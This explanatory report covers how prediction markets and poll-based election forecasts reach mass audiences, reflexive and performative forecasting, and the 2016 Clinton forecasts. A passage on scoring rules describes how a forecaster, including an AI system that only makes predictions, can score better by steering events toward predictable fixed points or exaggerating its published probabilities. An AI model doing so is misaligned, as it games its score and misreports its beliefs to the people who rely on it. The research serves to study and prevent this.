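# Effects of showing crowd forecast probabilities to mass audiences

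## How crowd forecasts are made and how they reach the public

A crowd forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, drawn from what many people believe, intend or bet on. Prediction market prices and poll-based forecasts are the two kinds that reach large audiences. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. A poll-based forecast uses a statistical model to turn polls and other data into a win probability, the stated chance that a candidate or party wins. Poll-based forecasts gained their standing in the United States when Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight did remarkably well in 2008 and 2012, according to CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026). Market prices spread to television news and finance pages from late 2025.

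An election forecast, unlike a forecast of rain, could influence what it predicts, because it reaches the people who will decide the election, as well as those who fund the campaigns and those who will have to accept the result. Its effect on this audience is therefore a separate question from its accuracy, though it helps to know how the forecast is made.

### Prices as probabilities

The two best-known exchanges are Kalshi, a federally regulated New York company, and Polymarket, whose main platform is offshore and uses cryptocurrency. On both, a winning contract pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing (Sataua, 2026, *Most Americans oppose election betting*). Prices typically range from 1 to 99 cents.

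Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and trades at 70 cents. A trader who thinks the candidate has an 80% chance expects an average payout of 80 cents, so she buys for an expected profit of 10 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to profit by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the money on the two sides balances. If the price settles at 70 cents, observers take the crowd's estimate to be 70%. In theory, this estimate can be good even if the crowd as a whole is ill-informed. The economist David Rothschild argues in Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* that well-informed traders can move the price to where they think it belongs, however many ill-informed ones are betting.

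A market price is only an approximate guide to an event's probability, partly because of fees. If a trade costs 2 cents, nobody whose estimate lies between 68% and 72% has a motive to correct a price of 70 cents. Delay also affects prices. When savings earn 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today. People who cannot afford to lose their stake also bet less than their beliefs would justify, so the price partly reflects traders' wealth and willingness to take risks. According to Undark, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien documented American election markets that overvalued underdogs, so a displayed 5% may be too high.

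Displayed probabilities are most distorted in thin markets, where so little money is on offer that a small trade moves the price a lot. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) classed the vast majority of midterm markets as thin. The displayed figure is usually the midpoint between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers ask, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) by the head of an AI forecasting company. If the highest offer is 60 cents and the lowest asking price is 80, the screen shows 70%, even though nobody has agreed to trade at 70 cents.

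More money in a market does not reliably make its forecast more accurate. The Asterisk analysis covered 5,703 settled Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on subjects its author judged useful. Heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that ran for 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. One possible explanation, according to the essay, is that some high-volume markets consist of a few people staking thousands of dollars each. A television viewer who sees a 70% forecast cannot tell whether it came from a market with thousands of traders or one with five.

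### From polls to a win probability

Wlezien calls comparing polls with prediction markets "kind of silly", because polls record whom people support, while markets reflect who traders think will win. To turn poll results into a forecast, a modeller has to add an estimate of error.

The usual recipe starts with an average of the polls, often with more weight on recent and large ones, and sometimes with an adjustment for things like the state of the economy. This gives an expected vote share, the percentage of votes the candidate should get. The modeller then looks at how far such averages missed in past elections and expresses the typical miss as a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, the win probability in a two-candidate race is the part of the curve that lies above 50%:

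win probability = Φ((expected vote share − 50) / standard deviation)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If a candidate's expected vote share is 52% and the standard deviation is 3 points, the candidate's lead over 50% is two thirds of a standard deviation, and the win probability is about 75%. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the same lead is two standard deviations, and the win probability is about 98%.

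| Expected vote share | Standard deviation 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 84% | 69% | 63% |
| 52% | 98% | 84% | 75% |
| 53% | 99.9% | 93% | 84% |

The headline probability depends heavily on how much error the modeller assumes the polls share, and readers seldom see that assumption. A single poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 1.6 points (one standard deviation), and averaging ten such polls cuts this to half a point. But polls also tend to miss in the same direction, because the same sorts of people decline to answer all of them and pollsters make similar guesses about who will vote. Averaging doesn't reduce this shared error. A modeller who ignored it would call a candidate polling at 52% a near-certain winner. Two competent modellers with identical polls can publish win probabilities of 75% and 98% because they disagree about its size.

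For an American presidential election, the model has to do this state by state. It simulates thousands of elections in which the states' errors are partly correlated, and a candidate's win probability is the fraction of those elections that the candidate wins.

Markets and models are not independent, since traders read polls. A broadcaster that shows a poll lead next to favourable odds may seem to offer two separate pieces of evidence, when the odds are largely based on polls.

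### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. According to *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026), Kalshi claims that events its prices give a 60% chance happen nearly 60% of the time.

One result cannot refute a 70% forecast, because the forecast allows for the favourite to lose three times in ten. If a rival forecaster had given the favourite a 50% chance, a loss would be weak evidence for the rival, favouring them by 5 to 3, because they gave that outcome 50% and the first forecaster gave it 30%. If the first forecaster had said 99%, the same loss would favour the rival by 50 to 1, and people would be right to doubt the first forecaster's model.

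Donald Trump's victory in 2024 was almost no evidence that prediction markets forecast better than polls, though many took it as proof. Polymarket's prices gave him a 58% chance of winning, while most poll-based forecasts suggested a very close race. A win is only 1.16 times as likely at a 58% chance as at a 50% chance. The economist Rajiv Sethi, who with colleagues compared Polymarket with three statistical models of that election, told Undark that the result was a single data point. Their study found Polymarket not much better than the models on the presidential race and particularly poor on the races for Congress, where there was less trading.

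Testing calibration takes many forecasts, because even a perfect forecaster who gives 100 independent events a 70% chance should expect anywhere from about 61 to 79 of them to happen. Election results are rarely independent, since a polling error in one Senate race usually affects the others on the same night. Calibration alone is also too weak a test. Someone who gave both candidates 50% in every two-way race would be perfectly calibrated but would never indicate which candidate was more likely to win. Analysts therefore add measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), which rewards forecasters for being both confident and right. For the 2026 midterms, a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found markets no better than poll-based forecasts until shortly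 before Election Day.

### The audience in late 2026

Within about a year, market odds moved from specialist websites into ordinary news. Google announced that Google Finance users would be able to ask about future events in the search box and get data from Kalshi and Polymarket. The Defiant's *Google Finance to Add Support for Prediction Markets Polymarket, Kalshi* dates this plan to November 6. Yahoo Finance added Polymarket in November 2025. At the start of December, CNN agreed to run a live ticker of Kalshi prices and to use them in its reporting on politics, news, culture and weather. CNN pays no licence fee and has promised not to use any other market's data, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025).

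CNBC followed two days later with a multi-year exclusive deal, which Kalshi (2025) announced, and planned a ticker for some of its programmes. In January Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) announced that Polymarket data would appear across the publisher's consumer titles, including The Wall Street Journal and Barron's. Kalshi's April agreement with Fox covers Fox News, Fox Business and Fox Weather, according to Fox Corporation's *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media* (2026). However, TheWrap's *Fox Corp, Kalshi Strike Deal to Bring Prediction Data to TV, Streaming* reported that Fox News keeps the data out of its election coverage because it has its own election data team.

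At the end of September 2026, CBS's elections director, Anthony Salvanto, began presenting the network's polls on control of the House and Senate alongside Kalshi's odds, under a graphic labelled "Kalshi prediction market odds". He gave viewers a fair account of the difference, saying that polls let people express how they feel and that markets show what traders think may happen, according to Zhang (2026), in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*. CBS News' *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* describes Kalshi as sponsoring the use of its data.

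Most people who see these odds never trade on them. According to company figures in CBS News' *Kalshi debuts a midterm election hub*, about 75% of visitors to Kalshi's own site check the odds and 25% trade. Those figures leave out people who see the odds on television or in a newspaper, so the true share who don't trade must be higher.

Surveys find that few people trade on prediction markets, though their estimates differ and several of their sponsors have a position on the industry. The American Institute for Boys and Men, which worries about gambling among young men, commissioned Ipsos to survey 2,363 adults in February and March 2026. Axios' *Prediction markets more like gambling than investing, Americans say* reported that about one in five were very or somewhat familiar with prediction markets and about 4% had used one in the previous six months. In the same poll, 42% had not heard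 of them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets*. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults around the start of October, and 7% said they had used a prediction market to bet money. Kalshi called that poll biased, but it objected to the questions about approval of betting, which have little bearing on how many people bet.

Navigator Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters in early April (*Navigator Update 4.20.26*, 2026) and found that 71% had recently heard little or nothing about prediction markets (*Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It*). The polling firm SSRS found in its Sports Poll that 5% of adults trade on sports (*How many Americans use prediction markets for sports*). Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, so the number who trade on elections is probably even smaller.

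Two surveys found much higher rates. Scripps News, with Talker Research, found that 19% of 2,000 Americans had placed bets on prediction markets. The investment firm Paradigm (2026), whose write-up argues the industry's case, paid Echelon Insights to survey 1,008 likely voters in February, and found that 17% bet money and another 19% only browsed the odds. Part of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, since "in the last six months" excludes people whom "have you ever" includes. Paradigm's respondents also came from an online sample exchange rather than a random draw, and such panels may well attract people who use betting apps. The single-digit figures look more reliable for the adult population. Still, Paradigm's results suggest that people who only look may outnumber people who bet, even among those who seek out the odds.

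Trading volume is a poor guide to how widely the odds are shown. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reported $2.7 billion in trading on the midterms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Yet the odds appeared in far more places in 2026 than in 2024.

### What a displayed probability could change

The most direct effect of seeing a 70% forecast is that people revise their beliefs about who will win, and they may do so wrongly. Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, told CJR that people see 70% and round it up to 100%. Others may mistake a 70% chance of winning for 70% of the vote, which would be a landslide.

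A forecast can change people's beliefs about an election without changing their behaviour. If it does change behaviour, it may affect turnout. Voting takes time, and the reward depends partly on pivotality, the real or perceived chance that one vote decides the election. Lopsided odds make a vote look less likely to matter, for the favourite's supporters as well as the underdog's. A fall in turnout does not prove that a forecast changed the result, because the margin stays the same if equal numbers on each side stay home.

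Vote choice can change even when turnout doesn't. Some voters may move towards the side they expect to win (a bandwagon effect) while others move towards the side they expect to lose (an underdog effect), and the two effects can cancel out in the total. With three or more candidates, supporters of a candidate with no realistic chance may also vote tactically for one of the leading two.

Other forecasters also see the number. A modeller whose result is far from the market price may look for a reason to adjust that result, and a trader may defer to a famous model. Such herding, or copying others' judgement instead of using one's own information, makes forecasts agree more without making them better informed. Wlezien says markets could also affect funders' behaviour and candidates' decisions to enter or leave a race, and guesses that the overall influence is not massive but "might be greater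 than zero".

People can have an incentive to manipulate a market even if none of this is true. A wealthy partisan who merely believes that good odds bring in donations or votes has a reason to place bets that raise a candidate's odds, and showing those odds to a wide audience makes the spending look more worthwhile. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, told Levy that in a market with plenty of money and strong traders the price "will snap back" and the manipulator will lose. His claim applies only to busy markets, and broadcasters can also quote odds from markets with little trading.

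Forecasts could reduce trust in the result even if they change no votes. Supporters who have seen their candidate at 80% for weeks may take a defeat as a sign of fraud, even though candidates given an 80% chance by a well-calibrated forecast lose one time in five. Levy found that election administrators were already discussing how to teach the public that market odds are neither polls nor vote counts.

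## Whether a forecast can stay accurate after it is published

Publishing a forecast can make it inaccurate by changing how people vote. Suppose a pollster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote and publishes that figure. If some voters then switch to the likely winner, the candidate gets more than 52%. Raising the forecast doesn't obviously solve the problem, because voters will respond to the new number too.

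A published forecast can influence the event it predicts, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. The forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. Two papers from 1954 showed that this was too pessimistic, because under fairly mild conditions there is at least one forecast that will still be correct after people have reacted to it.

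### Correct forecasts of a vote share

Two 1954 papers are based on the same idea. Herbert Simon's is about election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, is about the price of a commodity whose suppliers act on the price they expect.

If a forecaster publishes a vote share P, the candidate gets a share R(P) once voters have seen it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which makes P a fixed point of R. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So as P rises from 0% to 100%, the result starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it, and without jumps the two must be equal somewhere. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used the more general Brouwer fixed-point theorem, which also covers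 forecasts made of several numbers, such as the shares of five parties.

For example, suppose a candidate would get 52% if nobody published a forecast, and publication moves the result by a tenth of the distance between the forecast and 50%. With a bandwagon effect,

R(P) = 52 + 0.1 × (P − 50)

Publishing a forecast of 52% produces a result of 52.2%. Solving R(P) = P gives a fixed point of about 52.2%, where the published forecast matches the result. With an underdog effect, the plus sign in R(P) becomes a minus, and the fixed point is about 51.8%. In either case, a forecaster who ignored the response and published 52% would miss by 0.2 points. The sampling error of a single poll of 1,000 people is about eight times as large.

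In the bandwagon case, the forecaster could find the fixed point by trial and error, publishing 52%, then 52.2%, then 52.22%. But a fixed point can exist even where trial and error fails. Suppose the underdog effect is so strong that it shifts the result from 52% towards the underdog by one and a half times the forecast's distance from 50%. A forecast of 52% then produces a result of 49%, 49% produces 53.5%, and 53.5% produces 46.75%. Each correction makes the next miss larger, and the forecaster names the wrong winner every time, even though a forecast of 50.8% would be exactly right.

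The forecaster has to know how voters respond to calculate that number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know every equation of the model, including how much people believe the forecast. A correct public forecast could therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. When voters respond weakly, misjudging their response causes only a small error. In the bandwagon example, if the forecaster publishes 52.2% but voters respond only half as strongly as she assumed, she misses by about 0.1 percentage points.

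Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that correct public forecasts are possible if correct private ones are, and that the main difficulty is making correct private forecasts. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes their conclusion at length.

### When people's responses jump

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables, because voters pick one candidate or another and totals change by whole votes. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in the world, and thought the proof redundant, since everyone already knew that public election forecasts sometimes come true. Simon replied, and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 John Barrow, of the University of Sussex, repeated the objection about continuous variables in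 a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Votes do come in whole numbers, but this makes little difference in a large electorate. If a million people vote, the result moves in steps of 0.0001 percentage points. As long as changing the forecast by one step changes only a handful of votes, some forecast will be right to within a handful of votes, which is accurate enough for any practical use.

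A bigger problem arises when a small change in the forecast causes a jump in people's behaviour. Suppose voters look only at who is ahead, and a candidate forecast to get 50% or more of the vote gets 49%, while one with a lower forecast gets 51%. Then no published number is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example from the Covid pandemic. If the published chance of many infections is above 50%, the authorities impose social distancing and infections stay low. If it is 50% or less, they do nothing and infections climb, so every forecast from 0% to 100% is wrong.

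Their solution is to publish a conditional forecast, which predicts many infections without distancing and few with it. This stays correct because the forecast influences infections only through the decision on distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows only which variables affect which can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the variables she conditions on block every route from the forecast to the outcome. This is hard to do for an election, where published odds might affect turnout, vote choice and donations. A television audience would also learn little about who is going to win from a forecast conditional on all of these.

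Aubert said that whether responses are smooth enough is an empirical question. Grunberg and Modigliani thought responses normally were. But in *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

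### Several correct win probabilities

Market odds and poll-based forecasts give the audience a win probability rather than a vote share. The 1954 argument still applies, since a probability lies between 0 and 1, but the published number now affects the vote share, which in turn determines the probability. Let m be the candidate's expected lead over 50% before voters respond to the forecast, and σ the standard deviation of the error in the expected share. Let k be the number of points of vote share that the candidate gains as the published probability q goes from 0 to 1. A correct forecast then satisfies

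q = Φ((m + k(q − 0.5)) / σ)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Take a candidate with an expected share of 51% and a standard deviation of 3 points. If nobody responds to the forecast, the win probability is 63%. With a bandwagon effect of one point (k = 1) the correct forecast is about 65%, and with an underdog effect of the same size (k = −1) it is about 62%.

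A strong bandwagon effect raises a new difficulty, because more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose the race is level, so that m = 0. Then 50% is always a fixed point. Others appear only if the right-hand side of the equation rises faster than q itself as q passes 50%. Its slope there is k/σ times the height of the standard bell curve at its centre, which is about 0.399. The slope exceeds 1 when

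k > σ / 0.399 ≈ 2.5σ

With a standard deviation of 3 points, k has to exceed about 7.5 points.

| Bandwagon effect k, when σ is 3 points | Correct win probabilities in a level race |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 50% |
| 6 points | 50% |
| 9 points | 14%, 50% and 86% |
| 12 points | 3%, 50% and 97% |

When k is 9 points, two forecasters with identical polls could publish 14% and 86%, and each forecast would be correct if it were the only one the public saw. A forecast of 50% would also be correct, but a small departure from it grows with each update. Publishing 55% raises the true probability to 56%, publishing 56% raises it to 57%, and a forecaster who keeps updating ends up at 86%.

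Few elections could have a bandwagon effect this large. At the threshold of 7.5 points, replacing a forecast of certain defeat with one of certain victory would turn a loss of about 46% to 54% into a win of 54% to 46%. A review of the research available in 1967, summarised by Rochberg, found no evidence that polls or early results had a large net effect on elections, though it could not rule out small effects. If voters' responses to a forecast are small and smooth, only one win probability would be accurate after it is published, and it is close to the one a forecaster would calculate by ignoring those responses.

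The threshold falls as election day approaches, because the standard deviation shrinks. At a standard deviation of 1 point, a bandwagon effect of 2.5 points is enough. The equation also assumes that voters respond equally to every extra percentage point of probability, and the threshold is much lower if they notice only who the favourite is. For example, if a candidate in a level race gains 1.5 points of vote share when the published probability is above 50% and loses 1.5 points when it is below, a forecast of either 69% or 31% would be accurate if published.

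The size of k probably varies with the source and the audience. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) proposes that a market price influences behaviour most when it is widely visible and credible and its changes last, and that political elites respond to it far more than voters do. The paper's measure of how credible a price move looks is new, so this is better read as a hypothesis about when k is large.

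Bank runs are a more plausible case of several fixed points. A bank can't pay all its depositors at once, so each of them has a reason to withdraw if the others seem likely to. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. After readers respond, the true probability is

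f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper would be equally right if it published either 10% or 90%, though the depositors would much prefer 10%. As in the level election, the middle number is fragile, because a forecast slightly below 60% makes the probability of a run lower than the forecast, and one slightly above makes it higher.

Palacio-Vera explains the difference between such situations by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In Palacio-Vera's model, when a group contains many hermits, a forecaster who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true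 even if the private one was wrong, so a good record in that setting is poor evidence of skill.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and their paper started a line of research under that name.

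Their framework describes a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Using the model produces a distribution of cases and outcomes, D(θ), which differs from one model to another. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each prediction is. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the first model brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that the model itself brings about. For a single probability scored by squared error, a stable forecast is a fixed point in the 1954 sense, but an optimal forecast may not be.

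Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. In a simple version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which is exactly right once published. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the chance of heads is then only 72.5%. Its expected squared error is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 for the stable forecast. Exaggerating makes the coin slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the 2.5-point inaccuracy adds.

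Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if three conditions hold. The loss has to be smooth, meaning that its slope never changes abruptly. It has to be strongly convex, or curved like a bowl with no flat stretches. And the data have to react weakly enough to the model:

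ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the vote-share example with a bandwagon effect, this factor is 0.1, which is why trial and error worked quickly. With the very strong underdog effect, the factor is 1.5, and the forecasts moved further apart.

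If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to the data.

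These results apply better to a lender that sees thousands of new applicants a month than to an election forecaster. The theory assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. An election forecaster gets only one result every few years, and by then voters may trust forecasts more or less than they did before.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes an earlier assumption by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is closer to how forecasts reach a news audience, which sees only the published number. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that a stable model can be far from optimal, and found conditions under which developers can minimise the performative risk directly. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, the framework is closely related to economists' Stackelberg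 games, in which one player moves first and the others respond.

In 1954, Simon, as well as Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find one. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a method that learns calibrated forecasts from observed outcomes, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The method works even when a small change in the forecast makes people's responses jump, because the forecaster can randomise.

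If an event happens whenever its published chance is below 50% and never otherwise, no single number is correct, but a forecaster can randomise. If she tosses a coin each time to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%, the event will happen about half the time, which matches forecasts of about 50%. She will pass any calibration test that treats the two numbers as the same, but her forecasts will be useless for telling one case from another. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can satisfy strict tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

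### The forecaster's incentive to steer

A forecaster whose pay or reputation depends on accuracy may have a reason to influence the event. Suppose a client scores her by squared error, as in the Brier score. If she publishes a fixed point p, the event happens with probability p, and her expected squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If 10% and 50% are both fixed points, her expected error is 0.09 at the first and 0.25 at the second. Either forecast would be honest and calibrated, but she scores much better by publishing 10%, because doing so makes the outcome easier to predict. In the bank-run example, 10% and 90% both have an expected error of 0.09, while 60% has an error of 0.24. Her score is therefore a reason to avoid 60%, but not a reason to prefer the bank's survival to its collapse.

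Changing the scoring rule does not remove this incentive. The usual rules are strictly proper, meaning a forecaster who can't influence the event gets her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, a fixed point that lies between other fixed points never gives the best expected score. On a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore the highest or the lowest.

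Steering of this kind requires several fixed points, so it is a greater worry for bank runs than for ordinary elections. But a forecaster can gain by misreporting even when there is only one. If the true probability responds to the published one along a straight line, and she is scored by squared error, her best report (unless it is 0% or 100%) satisfies

published probability − true probability = α × (published probability − 50%)

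where α is the number of points by which the true probability moves for each point in the published one. She exaggerates towards certainty, and more so the more influence she has. In the coin example α is 0.1, and the gap is a tenth of 25 points. With α at 0.3 and a fixed point of 70%, she would publish 85% and the true probability would be 74.5%. In the election with a one-point bandwagon effect, where 65% was the correct forecast, her best report is about 67%. Few readers would notice the difference.

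Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule by constructing cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report. They also prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that a fixed point strictly between the extremes is the best report is zero. In their simulations of forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 random responses, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring reported probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. The simulated responses were often strong, so this figure shows how far a highly influential forecaster might stray and is not an estimate for a typical election model.

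Several researchers have looked for scoring rules that would prevent such misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model of yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, a client who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a rule that makes the misreporting as small as she likes. But all such rules require impractically uneven rewards. For example, the client might have to stake millions of dollars on accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. These rules also leave the forecaster preferring the highest or lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

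Their other remedies change what the forecaster optimises. She treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while choosing the forecast that best matches them, then updates them to reflect people's response to the forecast, and repeats. She therefore gets no credit for making the event more predictable. Repeated retraining and some forms of gradual and online learning work this way. Under suitable conditions, these methods end at or near a fixed point that depends on where they start. Oesterheld and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with proposals for AI systems that only make predictions, argue that a system using these methods would probably be safer than one that chooses the fixed point with the best score. A system using these methods could still settle on a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run.

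Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can fail even for conditional forecasts. One of their solutions is to score the forecaster on an estimate of the gap between her forecast and the probability it brings about. Suppose the client could observe two independent outcomes under the same forecast p, and recorded each as 1 or 0. The product

(p − first outcome) × (p − second outcome)

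has an expected value equal to the square of that gap. It is zero at every fixed point, so a forecaster who wants it as low as possible has no reason to prefer 10% to 50%. A lender with many similar borrowers could come close to this. An election forecaster couldn't, because nobody can hold the same election twice.

Prediction markets can partly solve this problem. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market price ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on it. A small trader can't change the event by moving the price, so she profits only by betting on the probability that will hold once the public has seen it. The price can then reflect the public's response without anyone having to calculate the fixed point. However, a trader rich enough to move the price alone still has a reason to influence the event.

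## The 2016 Clinton forecasts: misread probabilities and turnout

How much this matters depends on how strongly voters respond to published win probabilities. The 2016 US presidential election prompted most of the research. Nearly every forecaster expected Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump, and most were very sure of it. After losing, Clinton said nobody would ever know how many people had thought the race was over, "because the percentages kept being thrown at people". *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) quotes that remark and tests whether win probabilities make people overconfident and less likely to vote.

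### Why the forecasts ranged from 71% to 99%

FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Trump a 29% chance of winning. Betting markets gave him 18%, and four other models in a New York Times comparison gave him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%. The Princeton Election Consortium, the neuroscientist Sam Wang's site, gave Clinton the highest chance, 99% according to OUPblog. On election morning, *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) gave her 93%, under a revised assumption about polling error.

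These models used much the same polls and predicted much the same result. Drew Linzer, whose forecast gave Clinton an 88% chance of winning, wrote in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016) that every poll-based model's best estimate was that Clinton would win 323 of the 538 electoral votes, well above the 270 needed for the presidency. Trump won with 306.

The forecasters disagreed about how far the polls might all miss in the same direction. In a post for the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), Wang wrote that he had put this shared error at less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. In his final estimate, Clinton led by 2.2 points more than she needed for a tie in electoral votes. On a bell curve, changing only the standard deviation from 4 points to 0.9 raises the win probability for that margin from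 71% to 99%, the two ends of the published range.

Polling error shared across states matters most when a candidate has to win several states in which he is behind. Chance's *Epic Fail* lists one set of FiveThirtyEight's election-morning odds, which gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If polling errors in the three states were independent, his chance of winning all of them would be 0.8%. If the polls always missed together, it could be as high as 16.5%. He won all three. According to Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016), FiveThirtyEight did better than its rivals because its model allowed for a bias that affects every state.

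Linzer expected the errors to cancel out because, in 15 close states in 2012, Barack Obama beat his polls in eight and his opponent did better than expected in the other seven. But one election is weak evidence of how polls will err in the next. In 2016 the errors nearly all favoured Trump, whose margin was on average 5 points better across all states than in Linzer's polling averages.

Trump's victory was strong evidence against the most confident models but did little to distinguish between the others. It was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under one that gave Clinton a 99% chance, but only about twice as likely as under the New York Times's, which gave her 85%. Wang later told readers of the Princeton Election Consortium that he had assumed too small an error and that a realistic one would have given Clinton 68%. Presidential elections are too rare to show which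 forecasters are best, according to a paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Westwood whose opening appears in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts* (2024).

### Why the odds might affect turnout

The usual account of how a forecast could keep people at home comes from the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, who in 1968 extended earlier work by Anthony Downs. In their model, which Westwood and colleagues adopt, a person should vote if

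P × B + D > C

P is pivotality, the chance of casting the deciding vote. B is what the person gains if their preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty, and C is the cost of voting, such as an hour off work. A lopsided forecast lowers P but doesn't change the other three.

For a selfish voter in a large election, P × B, the chance of casting the deciding vote times the personal benefit of winning, is almost nothing. If P is one in ten million and a Clinton victory is worth $10,000 to the voter, the product is a tenth of a cent. A selfish person who still votes does so because of D, the satisfaction of voting itself, so a forecast that cuts P to one in a hundred million should make no difference.

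Researchers have given P a larger role in two ways. Riker and Ordeshook suggested that people may believe their vote could matter in a close race, even if the real odds are tiny. Westwood and colleagues build on this, arguing that people can hold that belief after seeing an inconclusive poll but not after seeing a high win probability. The statistician Andrew Gelman, with Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan, argued instead that B can be very large if voters care about other people. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate would bring a benefit worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total. A one-in-ten-million chance of securing that benefit is worth $3,000. A tenfold fall in P then removes $2,700 of that value, so even a well-informed voter has a reason to care how close the race is.

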